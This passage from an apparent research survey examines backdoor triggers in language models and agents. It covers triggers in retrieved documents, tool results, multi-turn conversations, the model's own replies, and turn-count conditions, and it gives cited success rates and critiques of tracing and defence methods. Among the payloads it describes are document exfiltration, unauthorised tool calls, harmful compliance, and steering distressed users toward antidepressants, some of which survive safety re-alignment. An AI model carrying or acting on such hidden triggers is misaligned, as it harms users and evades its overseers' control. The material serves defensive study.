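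The trigger may instead be in the query. In the running example, the user would end a question with "marigold" and the model would recite the retrieved documents rather than answer. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, trained models to do this. Their inputs contain the documents, then the question, then the trigger, so almost nothing separates the trigger from the payload. With 5% poisoned data, the small model Gemma-2B-IT recited the documents on an average of 94.1% of triggered queries across four medical datasets.

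*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also attaches the trigger to the query, but its models output the documents in encoded form. Success rates range from 58% to 100%. An attempt counts as successful if the recovered text overlaps enough with the documents, so these rates need a baseline too. On a dataset of computer code, models with no backdoor met the criterion in 40% to 44% of cases, probably because a normal answer often resembles the retrieved code.

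These models copy distant text, but the word at the end of the query triggers the copying. A tool could correctly trace every copied sentence to its source document and still miss that trigger.

Finally, an attacker can poison a document without anyone training the model, as in *Phantom* (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024). In Peng and colleagues' description of such attacks, the malicious document enters the collection, the system retrieves it, and the model gives a wrong answer or refuses to answer. Some versions work only when the query contains a certain word, but the model's weights contain no planted rule. If the document holds an instruction, the model follows it as it follows other instructions.

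In Peng and colleagues' tests, three attacks that simply told Gemma-2B-IT to repeat its context succeeded at most 1% of the time, but the trained backdoor succeeded 89.8% to 97.0% of the time, depending on the dataset. A trained model with the trigger in the document is the relevant case for tracing a distant cause.

This looser use of "backdoor" makes some results on agents hard to classify. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) injects triggers into an agent's planning, memory or tools. With a GPT-based model, triggers in memory persisted most often (77.97% of attacks), followed by those in tools (60.28%) and in planning (43.58%). These figures describe how a trigger spreads through an agent's workflow and are not evidence of how well a model has learned a planted rule.

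### Triggers in tool results

A tool result enters an agent's context much as a retrieved document does, and most of the evidence on triggers outside the user's request comes from studies of agents. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares triggers in a user's query with triggers in an observation, the text that the environment returns after an action. The agent in the study shops on a simulated website. In the query version, the user asks for sneakers and the agent looks only for Adidas ones. In the observation version, the agent searches normally but buys Adidas if the results include any.

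With 50 poisoned examples, the query version succeeded in 100% of cases and the observation version in 78%. With five, the rates were 37% and 17%. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is harder to make an agent respond to a trigger in an observation than to one in a query.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trigger location than it appears. The two versions plant different behaviours and use partly different test requests. An agent with no backdoor met the success criterion in 9% of cases in the observation version and in none in the query version. The observation is also closer to the purchase than the query is, so distance can't explain the observation version's lower success rate. The trigger and payload aren't fully separate either, because the agent can buy Adidas shoes only if the search results list them.

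Other results suggest that triggers can work as well in the system message as in the user's query. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports success rates above 94% for triggers in queries, and Pallakonda and colleagues achieved rates at least as high using a year in the system message as the trigger.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner case in *Kerkoporta*. They trained two coding agents, with about four and nine billion weights, to make a planted tool call in their next turn after a keyword appears in a tool result. The trigger distance is therefore the rest of the tool result plus whatever the model writes before the call. Matched examples contain the same tool result without the keyword.

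With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials on five software projects outside the training data. At half that proportion, success on these projects fell to between 32.7% and 63.4%. Testing only on held-out tasks from the training collection would have missed most of this drop, because success there was still at least 85.9%.

### When the model writes the trigger down

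The agents in *Kerkoporta* write out their reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned examples this reasoning mentions the trigger. When Syros and colleagues removed these mentions from the training examples, the success rate on the new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the larger one. The larger model still succeeded on 60.9% of familiar tasks, so it had learned something that did not carry over to new projects.

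The acknowledgement complicates tracing because it comes between the trigger and the payload. The planted call may depend mainly on the nearby acknowledgement, which depends on the keyword further back. In the running example, the model would first write "the system prompt contains marigold" and then add the library sentence. A tool that identified this remark as the cause would have found the last step but not the trigger. Researchers could test the remark's effect by deleting it from a triggered run, or inserting it into a run with no trigger, and seeing whether the library sentence follows.

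The recognition phrases in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* raise the same difficulty. They make it easier to see whether the signal has arrived, but they could also cause the payload, and they are closer to it than the trigger is.

### A condition near the start of the context

Syros and colleagues also trained a version with a distributed trigger. The model should make the planted call only if a tool result contains the keyword and the list of available tools includes a particular tool. That list comes near the start of the context, before the user's task and everything the agent has done so far.

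The training data includes examples with only the keyword and examples with only the tool. The researchers shuffled the tool list so the models could not rely on the tool's position, and they put half of the keyword-only examples in the format of a different coding program. The table gives the share of trials in which each model made the planted call.

| What the context contains | Smaller model | Larger model |
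|---|---|---|
| Keyword and tool | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Keyword only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool only | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Neither | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is good evidence that a planted action can depend on text near the start of an agent's context. Both models learned not to act on the keyword alone, although the smaller one often failed to respond to the full trigger. The training setup allowed sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, but these rates combine sessions of different lengths, so they don't show how success changes with distance from the tool list.

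A compromised web page or tool output can also cause a teacher agent to produce poisoned demonstrations, which then become training data for another model, as in one part of *Malice in Agentland* (2025). In one setup, 200 of the 4,000 examples were poisoned. Researchers who built a model organism this way would need to check what the teacher had done before treating the trigger as a known cause.

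### What later training leaves behind

While *Sleeper Agents* tested safety training, Zhan and colleagues tested training meant only to make an agent better at its job. Their trigger is a code comment, either in the task description or in text that the environment returns, and the payload is an unauthorised command. In the main setting, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs immediately after it was planted. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean records of successful work, and afterwards trained it with reinforcement learning on software tasks.

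The table shows the attack success rates that remained with the trigger in a randomly chosen place and in the earliest eligible place in the interaction.

| Model size | Random place, after fine-tuning | Random place, after reinforcement learning | Earliest place, after fine-tuning | Earliest place, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
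| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, but reinforcement learning had little effect. Even the rise from 6% to 12% could easily be chance, because each rate comes from only 100 inputs. In *Kerkoporta*, too, reinforcement learning barely changed the success rates, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger.

These results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which used other models, triggers and training data, but they show that a backdoor can lose most of its strength without any training aimed at it. How well the model learned the backdoor also matters, since Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors tended to survive fine-tuning better.

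After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model produced the payload on only 20 of 100 triggered inputs. Researchers who test a tool on a weakened backdoor like this should score the tool separately on the inputs where the payload appears.

### Tests that vary the gap

The two trigger positions that Zhan and colleagues compared come closest to testing depth, but they seem to vary the amount of text before the trigger, not the distance from trigger to payload. Zhan and colleagues chose the earliest position to see whether the backdoor would work with little interaction history. The results also show no consistent pattern. After fine-tuning, the earliest position gave a much lower rate in the 7-billion-parameter model but nearly the same rate in the 30-billion-parameter model.

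*The Ripple Effect* (2025) places a trigger word at the start, middle or end of news items and finds that the backdoor has side effects on other tasks at all three positions. This comparison does not measure whether the attack itself works better at one position than another.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* measures the backdoor's success as a gap grows within the trigger, rather than between the trigger and the payload. The trigger is the name "James Bond" in a text that the model must classify, and the payload is a wrong label. "James" and "Bond" are always adjacent in training, but for the test the researchers inserted up to 20 neutral tokens between them.

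One experiment compared a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" alone with models trained on several two-word triggers. The additional triggers had embeddings (the vectors a model first uses to represent tokens) that were close to those of "James Bond", moderately close or more distant.

| Tokens between the words | "James Bond" alone | With close triggers | With moderately close triggers | With more distant triggers |
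|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.76% | 88.16% | 88.47% | 88.21% |
| 1 | 74.28% | 89.09% | 82.16% | 70.34% |
| 2 | 50.00% | 89.78% | 75.16% | 51.12% |
| 3 | 45.14% | 87.21% | 73.44% | 48.73% |
| 20 | 43.72% | 86.43% | 65.32% | 45.73% |

In the model trained on one name, the trigger lost most of its effect once two or three tokens separated its words. "James" alone produced the wrong label 42.73% of the time, and "Bond" alone 40.76%. At a gap of 20 tokens, the pair worked hardly better than one of its words alone. An unrelated name produced the wrong label about 20% of the time, which is the baseline.

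The model trained with close triggers kept a success rate of 86.43% at 20 tokens. The researchers see this as evidence of long-range dependence between the two words, but it could also be because each half trigger often worked alone. In this model, "James" alone succeeded 70.90% of the time and "Bond" alone 51.81%. If each word acted independently on top of a 20% baseline, the two together would succeed about 82% of the time. This estimate is rough, and the same calculation gives 58% for the model trained on one name, well above the measured 44%. Still, a high success rate at 20 tokens does not prove that the model combined two separated words. A convincing test would need half triggers that rarely work alone, as in the tool-list experiment.

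The final word of the trigger stays in the same position relative to the label, and the largest gap is only 20 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about whether a complete trigger would still work 3,000 tokens before the payload.

A limited search turned up no study that moves a backdoor trigger to different depths in a long system prompt, or to different ranks among retrieved documents, and reports both rates at each position. A test of rank would have to account for distance, since moving the triggered document from first to last among ten documents of 300 tokens each brings the trigger 2,700 tokens closer to the answer. Search systems also tend to sort documents by relevance, so researchers would have to shuffle the documents to separate the effect of position from that of relevance.

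## Triggers spread across conversation turns

In a conversation, the parts of a distributed trigger can arrive in different messages. Suppose the library sentence should appear only if the user writes "marigold" in the first message and "teapot" in the second. The model writes a whole reply between the two words, so their trigger distances differ. "Teapot" may be a few tokens from the payload and "marigold" several hundred. The rule is a product of two conditions, each of which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not:

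$$\text{payload} = \mathbf{1}[\text{marigold in message 1}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{teapot in message 2}]$$

*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares this rule to threshold secret sharing, which Shamir published in 1979. The method divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing. If *k* is 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be another point on that line. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is consistent with every possible secret. In the analogy, the payload is the secret and the parts of the trigger are the shares.

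The analogy describes the behaviour the designers want, which the model may not learn. Geometry guarantees that one share reveals nothing about the secret, but a model learns its rule from examples, so researchers have to measure how it responds to half of the trigger. The analogy also applies only to the model's behaviour. "Marigold" alone should not change the answers, but it may still be detectable in the activations.

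### Topics as trigger parts

The parts of a trigger can be the topics of the user's questions rather than particular words, as in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024). In one setting, the user asks harmful questions about robbery and drugs in separate turns, in either order. In another, a harmless conversation about banks comes before a question about robbery. The payload in both settings is a harmful answer to the last question, which the model would normally refuse to answer.

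They trained TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B and Vicuna-7B on 2,000 triggered conversations for each setting. The rest of the data consisted of 2,000 conversations about each harmful trigger topic alone, 10,000 about other harmful requests (all with safe answers), and 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. They then fine-tuned the backdoored models on another 10,000 helpful conversations and 10,000 refusals, a step they call re-alignment, to imitate a user trying to make a downloaded model safer. The table gives the success rates on 100 triggered conversations. An attempt counts as a success only if the model handles the earlier question properly and then gives a harmful answer to the later one.

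| Model | Training | Two harmful topics | Banks, then robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B | No triggered conversations | 18% | 8% |
| TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B | Backdoored | 76% | 86% |
| TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B | Backdoored, then re-aligned | 65% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B | No triggered conversations | 12% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | Backdoored | 94% | 93% |
| Vicuna-7B | Backdoored, then re-aligned | 72% | 71% |

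When only one harmful trigger topic was present, the backdoored models still refused 88% to 96% of the time. Re-alignment weakened the backdoor but left most of it in place. In the smaller model, the backdoor still worked more than 50% of the time, even when the re-alignment data greatly outnumbered the data used to plant the backdoor or came from a different source.

A backdoor triggered by a single topic was much more fragile. Hao and colleagues trained TinyLlama to answer any question about robbery, and re-alignment cut the success rate from 78% to 10%. The re-alignment data included refusals on that topic, which contradict the single-topic rule but not a rule that requires two topics, because under that rule the model already refused when it saw only one. This plausibly explains the difference, and it suggests that later training may leave a distributed trigger intact unless the training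 data happens to include the full combination.

The rule the model learned in the bank setting is less clear. None of the groups of training data is designed to place a robbery question after a harmless conversation about something other than banks, such as gardening, so the model could have learned to answer robbery questions after any harmless conversation, whatever its topic.

A tool's answer is also harder to check when the triggers are topics instead of two fixed words, because researchers can't say precisely which tokens the tool should find. Many words in a message can signal that it is about banks, so no single token is the trigger and the trigger distance has no exact starting point.

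### Two words in two messages

Tong and colleagues used fixed strings as triggers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Meta-Llama-3-8B on half of UltraChat-200k, a collection of multi-turn conversations. In the triggered examples, they added one string to each of the user's first two messages and replaced the model's second reply with a fixed one-sentence refusal. They also made about as many half-trigger examples, in which they inserted only one of the strings and left the replies unchanged.

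They tried three kinds of string: rare letter combinations, which they call rare tokens; names placed before the user's message like a speaker label; and sequences found by an automated search. They counted the payload as present if a separate language model rated the reply as similar enough to the fixed refusal. The table shows the results for rare tokens. The last column is the share of ordinary conversations (those with neither string) in which the refusal appeared.

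| Model | Poisoning rate | Both strings | Only the earlier string | Only the later string | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 99.05% | 3.03% | 0.87% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 96.36% | 5.19% | 0.95% | 0.26% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 99.22% | 0.95% | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 74.98% | 38.32% | 37.75% | 35.53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 89.00% | 30.62% | 59.83% | 13.67% |
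| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 99.74% | 16.70% | 8.23% | 3.85% |

Mistral learned the combination well. Across all three kinds of string, it produced the payload at most 10.99% of the time when given only half the trigger. Llama-3 did much worse, which the last column helps to explain. At 5% poisoning it refused in more than a third of ordinary conversations, so adding either string alone raised that rate very little. At 10% it refused ordinary questions less often, but the later string alone produced the payload 59.83% of the time, so the model had partly learned that string as a complete trigger.

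Tong and colleagues suggest that smaller models learn such shortcuts more easily. This explanation is unconvincing because the two models are close in size, with about seven and eight billion weights, and Hao and colleagues found the opposite trend between one and seven billion. More poisoned data did not always raise the success rate. With names as the trigger, Mistral's rate fell from 97.58% at 5% poisoning to 85.11% at 20%. Tong and colleagues guess that the extra half-trigger examples made the model less sensitive to the full trigger. The drop could also be due to differences between random seeds, which Pallakonda and colleagues found to be very large in their agents.

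The half-trigger examples probably matter, but parts of a trigger can have a weak effect even without them. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) poisoned a model with the phrase "tell me seriously" in single inputs. The whole phrase succeeded 99.23% of the time, and "seriously" alone succeeded 20.94% of the time. The latter rate is well above Mistral's half-trigger rates for rare tokens, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

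### Testing the claim that position does not matter

Tong and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not depend on which messages contain the strings. They tested this on Mistral by changing the conversations after training. In one test they swapped the two strings. In another they kept the earlier string in the first message but moved the later one from the second message to the third. They also put the earlier string in both the first and second messages and left out the later one.

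| Strings | Poisoning rate | As in training | Swapped | Later string delayed by one turn | Earlier string twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 5% | 99.05% | 69.78% | 67.88% | 18.87% |
| Rare tokens | 10% | 96.36% | 85.45% | 64.94% | 20.95% |
| Rare tokens | 20% | 99.22% | 82.77% | 66.58% | 73.77% |
| Names | 5% | 97.58% | 98.44% | 54.37% | 0.17% |
| Names | 10% | 95.67% | 96.88% | 60.26% | 0.26% |
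| Names | 20% | 85.11% | 86.06% | 50.91% | 0.09% |
| Searched sequences | 5% | 93.94% | 93.59% | 75.58% | 75.58% |
| Searched sequences | 10% | 99.65% | 99.57% | 11.77% | 73.94% |
| Searched sequences | 20% | 79.48% | 79.22% | 29.61% | 5.89% |

The order of the trigger strings hardly matters when they are names or searched sequences, but swapping the rare tokens lowered the success rate by 11 to 29 percentage points. A delay of one turn reduced the success rate in all nine models, to between 11.77% and 75.58%. The claim of position invariance therefore holds at most for the order of some kinds of string.

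Tong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model forgetting earlier context. That may be right, but the delay both puts more text between the two strings and moves the payload from the second reply to the third. In training, the payload always came in the second reply, so the model may have learned the turn number as part of the trigger. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) deliberately plants a trigger that combines turn number and content.

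Two further tests could separate these explanations. Researchers could put the strings in the second and third messages, which keeps them in neighbouring turns but still delays the payload. Low success would suggest that the turn number matters. They could also keep the original turns and lengthen the reply between the strings, in which case low success would suggest that the amount of text matters. Varying the turns during training, as the design with balanced positions requires, would make the original claim easier to test.

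The last column shows how often the payload appeared when the earlier part of the trigger was used twice. With searched sequences at 5% poisoning, this produced the payload 75.58% of the time, although the earlier string alone never did. The model seems to have learned to respond to something closer to any two strange strings than to this specific pair. With names, repeating the earlier part almost never produced the payload, so those models did distinguish the two parts. Testing each half of the trigger once would not have revealed this difference.

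### A word-deletion method that missed both parts

Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI) looks for trigger words by scoring each word on how much the model's final hidden layer changes when the word is missing, then removes words with suspicious scores. Tong and colleagues adapted it to conversations and applied it to test inputs. On Mistral, with rare tokens as triggers and a 5% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate fell only from 99.05% to 98.96%. The largest drop among the 18 models was from 89.70% to 85.45%, and in some models the success rate rose slightly.

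They explain that single tokens of a distributed trigger have little effect on the output and only the combination matters. This explains why adding one string to an ordinary conversation has little effect. It doesn't fully explain the failure, because deleting either string from a fully triggered conversation should stop the payload. BKI may have scored the words of each message without the rest of the conversation, so that its input never contained more than half the trigger. The result is therefore clear evidence against this version of BKI, but weaker evidence against methods that delete words in general.

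A method can also remove a trigger without tracing any influence. ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, cut the backdoor's success rate in the same Mistral model to 1.73%. It finds odd words with a separate language model and never examines the backdoored one, so it would be just as likely to delete a harmless typo.

Tong and colleagues' own defence blocks the payload without looking for the trigger. As the model writes, the defence compares the final layer's prediction for the next token with the prediction from one of the last eight layers, and it lowers the scores of tokens that both favour. The adjustment is strongest at the start of the reply and fades from there. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 0.35% and 31.52%. This helps someone who wants to stop the refusal sentence, but it doesn't show which words caused it.

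### A trigger in the model's own reply

In the examples so far, the user has supplied every part of the trigger. In a conversation, the model's input also includes its own earlier replies, which can contain a trigger. In a harmless example, the user asks about orange garden flowers, the model mentions "marigold", and its next reply ends with the library sentence. The user never wrote the code word, so searching the user's messages would not find it.

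Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained four models on this pattern. The trigger is the word "dormant" in the model's first reply, and the payload is compliance with a harmful request in the next turn. Each triggered training example has a matched partner with the same two user messages. In the partner, the first reply gives nearly the same one-sentence answer without "dormant", and the second reply refuses. They also chose first questions for training that did not hint at the word, so that the question could not easily become the trigger instead. At 5% poisoning, the 1,000 training conversations included 50 triggered examples and 50 partners.

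At test time the model wrote its own first reply, and researchers sorted the conversations by whether that reply contained "dormant". The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with at 5% poisoning. The middle column covers questions that were meant to make the model use the word but did not.

| Model | "Dormant" appeared | "Dormant" did not appear | Unrelated first turn |
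|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.75% | 11.11% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.00% | 3.92% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 100.00% | 17.33% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.78% | 0.00% | 0% |

The word "dormant" makes a large difference. But even when the word was absent, Gemma complied far more often after a question meant to bring it out than after an unrelated one. Related words in the question or reply may have partly activated the backdoor. Each test set had only 100 two-turn conversations, so some of these rates are based on a few dozen cases.

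When the planted trigger is a word the model writes itself, the causal chain has an extra step. The user's question makes the word likely to appear in the reply, and the reply then influences the next answer. A tool could reasonably identify either the question or the word as the cause, so researchers must decide in advance which one counts as correct. They can separate the effects of the question and the word by keeping the question and editing the reply. In *Kerkoporta*, by contrast, the agent's remarks repeated a trigger that had already appeared in a tool result.

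### A small shift in the refusal direction

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the backdoored Llama-2 model. Earlier research had found a direction in the residual stream that is associated with refusing requests. To estimate it, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and subtracted one average activation from the other, using the last token of each instruction:

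$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad p = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The projection *p* measures how far an activation *h* lies along the direction *r*, and the model is normally more likely to refuse when *p* is higher. The experiment used 100 pairs of conversations that differed in exactly one word. In each pair, the model's first reply contained "dormant" in one conversation and a neutral word such as "serene" in the other, and the same harmful request followed.

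At the final layer, the mean projection was 71.04 with the neutral word and 67.89 with "dormant". It was lower with "dormant" in 95 of the 100 pairs, which is too consistent to plausibly be chance. The effect size (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was 1.18.

But the shift is only 3.15, or about 4% of the starting value. This kind of effect size measures how consistent a change is, not how much it matters. A shift of 0.03 would have the same effect size if the variation between pairs were also a hundred times smaller. Judging whether 3.15 is enough to turn a refusal into compliance would require knowing how the model's answers change as the projection falls.

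The measurement is also hard to interpret because it was taken at the final layer, where the activation at the last token mostly encodes the model's prediction of the next word. A model that is about to comply predicts a different opening word from one that is about to refuse, and that difference alone could lower the projection. The drop may therefore be a result of the decision rather than its cause. The projection also describes only one of several thousand dimensions, so other directions in the residual stream may have changed much more.

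Zhang and colleagues call the result direct proof that the trigger depresses the refusal signal. The result shows that the projection falls, but they report no intervention to test whether the fall causes the model to comply. Researchers could add 3.15 back to the projection in conversations with "dormant" and see if the model refuses again, and subtract 3.15 in conversations with "serene" and see if it complies. They could also repeat the measurement on a model with no backdoor, since "dormant" and "serene" have different meanings and swapping them might move the projection slightly in any model.

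The evidence also covers only a short distance. All the dialogues had two turns, with the trigger in the reply just before the harmful request, and the test questions asked for one-sentence replies. One turn is therefore perhaps a few dozen tokens here, far fewer than the 3,000 in the running example. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the word would still work after several more turns.

### Payloads that continue over later turns

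A payload can also last for several turns. If the library sentence ended every reply after the trigger, the trigger distance would grow with each exchange. The trigger would also become harder to trace, because the model could repeat the sentence just by following the pattern in its earlier replies.

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, studied payloads of this kind in models that guide a user through a conversation. Most of their experiments use Chinese-language counselling dialogues. The trigger is a phrase meaning "extremely desperate" in a user's message, and the payload steers the conversation towards medical treatment. They trained versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the PsyDT and PsyDial datasets, with 100 to 500 poisoned dialogues.

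The payload took three forms. In the simplest, the model names a specific antidepressant in its next reply, which succeeded in 82.09% to 91.79% of cases with 500 poisoned dialogues. The second spreads the steering over three scripted stages. All three stages succeeded in 56.72% to 66.42% of dialogues, although the opening stage alone succeeded in more than 91%. The third is open-ended: the model keeps steering for 15 replies while a language model plays the user, and 75.07% to 92.93% of the replies recommended some kind of professional help or treatment.

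Judging the backdoor's persistence from that last range requires a baseline, because recommending professional help is a normal response to someone in despair. Xia and colleagues gave an unpoisoned model the same conversation history at every step, including the backdoored model's earlier replies, and compared the two models' next replies. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the unpoisoned models recommended help in 43.38% to 67.26% of replies. The difference due to poisoning was 7.81 to 49.55 percentage points.

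The difference was also concentrated near the trigger. In 19 of 20 combinations of dataset, model and amount of poisoned data, it was smaller in steps 11 to 15 than in steps 1 to 3. For Llama3 on PsyDT with 500 poisoned dialogues, it fell from 56.22 points to 4.78. On PsyDial it fell from 70.15 to 21.19, so some of the effect lasted.

The backdoored models generally kept steering. They recommended treatment more often in the later steps in 17 of the 20 cases, but the unpoisoned models did so in all 20. Once a conversation has turned to treatment, a normal model tends to stay on that subject. By the tenth reply, the immediate cause of a recommendation may be the earlier replies, with the trigger acting mainly through them.

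Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. On PsyDT, GPT-4o judged the backdoored models' replies and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the unpoisoned models' replies, so a gap of a few points could come from the judges. On PsyDial, the same judge evaluated both sets of replies, and the narrowing still appears. The histories also came from conversations with the backdoored model, so the comparison does not show how the conversations would have gone with an unpoisoned model.

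Both models received the trigger phrase, so the comparison isolates the effect of poisoned training, not that of the phrase at each step. To test the phrase's effect in the running example, researchers could take a conversation in which four replies end with the library sentence and make three altered copies: one without "marigold", one without the four sentences, and one without either. If the fifth reply still contains the sentence when "marigold" is removed but not when the earlier sentences are removed, the model is continuing its own pattern. A tool that pointed to those earlier replies would be correct about the fifth reply, even though "marigold" started the pattern.

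## Triggers that depend on turn number or length

Tong and colleagues' models may have accidentally learned to rely on the turn number, because the payload always came in the second reply. Researchers who use a structural trigger teach the model this kind of condition on purpose. In the running example, the library sentence might appear in every reply from the ninth onwards, or whenever the input is at least 3,000 tokens long, whatever the messages are about.

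### How a model can count

No word in the input gives the turn number or length, so the model has to compute it. Language models already do something similar with ordinary text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, which also isn't given in the input. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variation in that count.

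Several attention heads build the count together. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the text after it. The heads switch at different distances, and their combined output gives a fairly good estimate of the count. To check that the model uses this estimate, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

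A single head could in principle count turns more simply. The chat format puts a marker at the start of every message. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the first token of the input and to each of the *n* markers that open a user message, and no weight to anything else. The first token then receives

$$a_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is 0.111 at the eighth user message and 0.100 at the ninth. Later layers could turn that difference into a decision. If the head instead attended equally to all *L* tokens, the first token would receive 1/*L*, and the head would measure length. Going from 89 to 90 tokens changes this weight by only about 1%, so an exact length is harder to detect than an exact turn. These heads are only an illustration, because researchers have not identified the heads that do the counting in the backdoored models described below.

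### Why "which token caused this?" may have no good answer

Suppose the payload appears once the input length *L* reaches a threshold τ. For a triggered input, the effect of deleting one token is

$$\mathbf{1}[L \ge \tau] - \mathbf{1}[L-1 \ge \tau] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L = \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } L > \tau \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 3,000 and an input of exactly 3,000 tokens, deleting any token stops the library sentence, so every token appears to be the cause. With 3,001 tokens, deleting any single token has no effect, so no token appears to be the cause. Replacing one token with another has no effect in either case. A method that divides credit fairly among interchangeable tokens would give each an equal, tiny share, which is correct but does not reveal the rule.

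A turn-number trigger is easier to test than a length trigger because researchers can delete a whole exchange. If the payload appears from the ninth reply onward, removing any one of the eight earlier exchanges should stop it at the ninth reply. To stop it at the twelfth, researchers would have to remove four. For both kinds of trigger, the informative answer is a property of the whole input, either its turn count or its length, and the internal signal that carries it.

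Individual tokens can still affect the output by disrupting the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in some code files, into ordinary text without changing the line's length. Attention heads that normally attended to the line break now also attended to these characters, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. A tool that pointed to "@@" would have found a real influence on the output but not the condition the model was checking.

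### A backdoor that starts with the ninth reply

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* plants a backdoor in four open models, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The models give eight normal replies, and from the ninth on they give a fixed sentence announcing that they are backdoored. The average attack success rate was 98.10%, and the clean rate, the share of other turns without that sentence, was 99.96%. On two collections of conversations not used in training, the averages were 91.73% and 98.95%.

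The ninth reply is the best test of whether the model has learned the turn number, because in later replies the model could copy the sentence from earlier ones.

The training objective adds four weighted terms, called poison, clean, punish and entropy, to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The poison term rewards the fixed sentence from the ninth reply on, and the clean term rewards the normal answer before that. The punish term directly lowers the probability of the fixed sentence in the first eight replies, because a model can give the normal answer even when the fixed sentence is almost as likely. The entropy term favours spreading the model's internal activity over many dimensions, so that the behaviour relies less on a few of them.

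The researchers removed three of these terms from the Qwen model's training, one after another. The success rate stayed above 99% throughout, but the clean rate fell sharply.

| Terms removed | Clean rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | 97.44% | 0.717 |
| Punish and clean | 5.61% | 0.486 |
| Punish, clean and entropy | 0% | 0.692 |

With only the poison term left, the model gave the fixed sentence at every turn, so it had learned the payload without the condition. The clean term appears to contribute most to teaching the condition, but the researchers removed it only after removing the punish term, so it is unclear how much it matters when the punish term is present. The general-knowledge score also recovered when they removed the entropy term, so that term may have caused some of the drop in the second row.

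In another version, the payload is a shorter, lower-quality answer. From the ninth reply on, the model answers in a single sentence that is still relevant to the question. GPT-4 rated these replies 1.9 to 3.3 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than those of models without the backdoor. At earlier turns, the difference ranged from 0.4 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Because this payload has no fixed sentence to trace, a tool that explains one output token at a time would have to explain why the model stopped writing early.

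### Separating turns from tokens

A model that appears to count turns might instead be measuring length, because conversations get longer with each turn. To distinguish the two, the researchers gave the DeepSeek model conversations in which the earlier messages were short, medium or long.

| Reply | Earlier messages | Average input length in tokens | Replies with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | Short | 1,842 | 96.90% |
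| Ninth | Medium | 2,975 | 98.60% |
| Ninth | Long | 3,885 | 97.00% |
| Eighth | Long | 3,842 | 0.16% |

The last two rows have almost the same length but opposite results. The first row rules out a length threshold near 3,860 tokens as the explanation, because the payload appears there at less than half that length. This is good evidence that the model responds to the number of turns, and it comes from inputs as long as those in the running example. However, the researchers ran the control on only one of the four models.

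The control does not show whether the model counts user messages, model replies or the markers around them, because all three increase together. Researchers could separate these counts by inserting extra markers around empty messages, or by merging two user messages into one.

When the researchers replaced each model's own role labels with the generic words "User" and "Response" but kept the rest of the chat format, the success rate stayed between 86.18% and 99.95%, so the models don't depend on one particular label. In a stronger test, the researchers rewrote 60% of the conversations in a foreign format, with different labels, separators and message boundaries but the same content in the same order. In the rewritten conversations, the payload appeared only 4.6% of the time on average.

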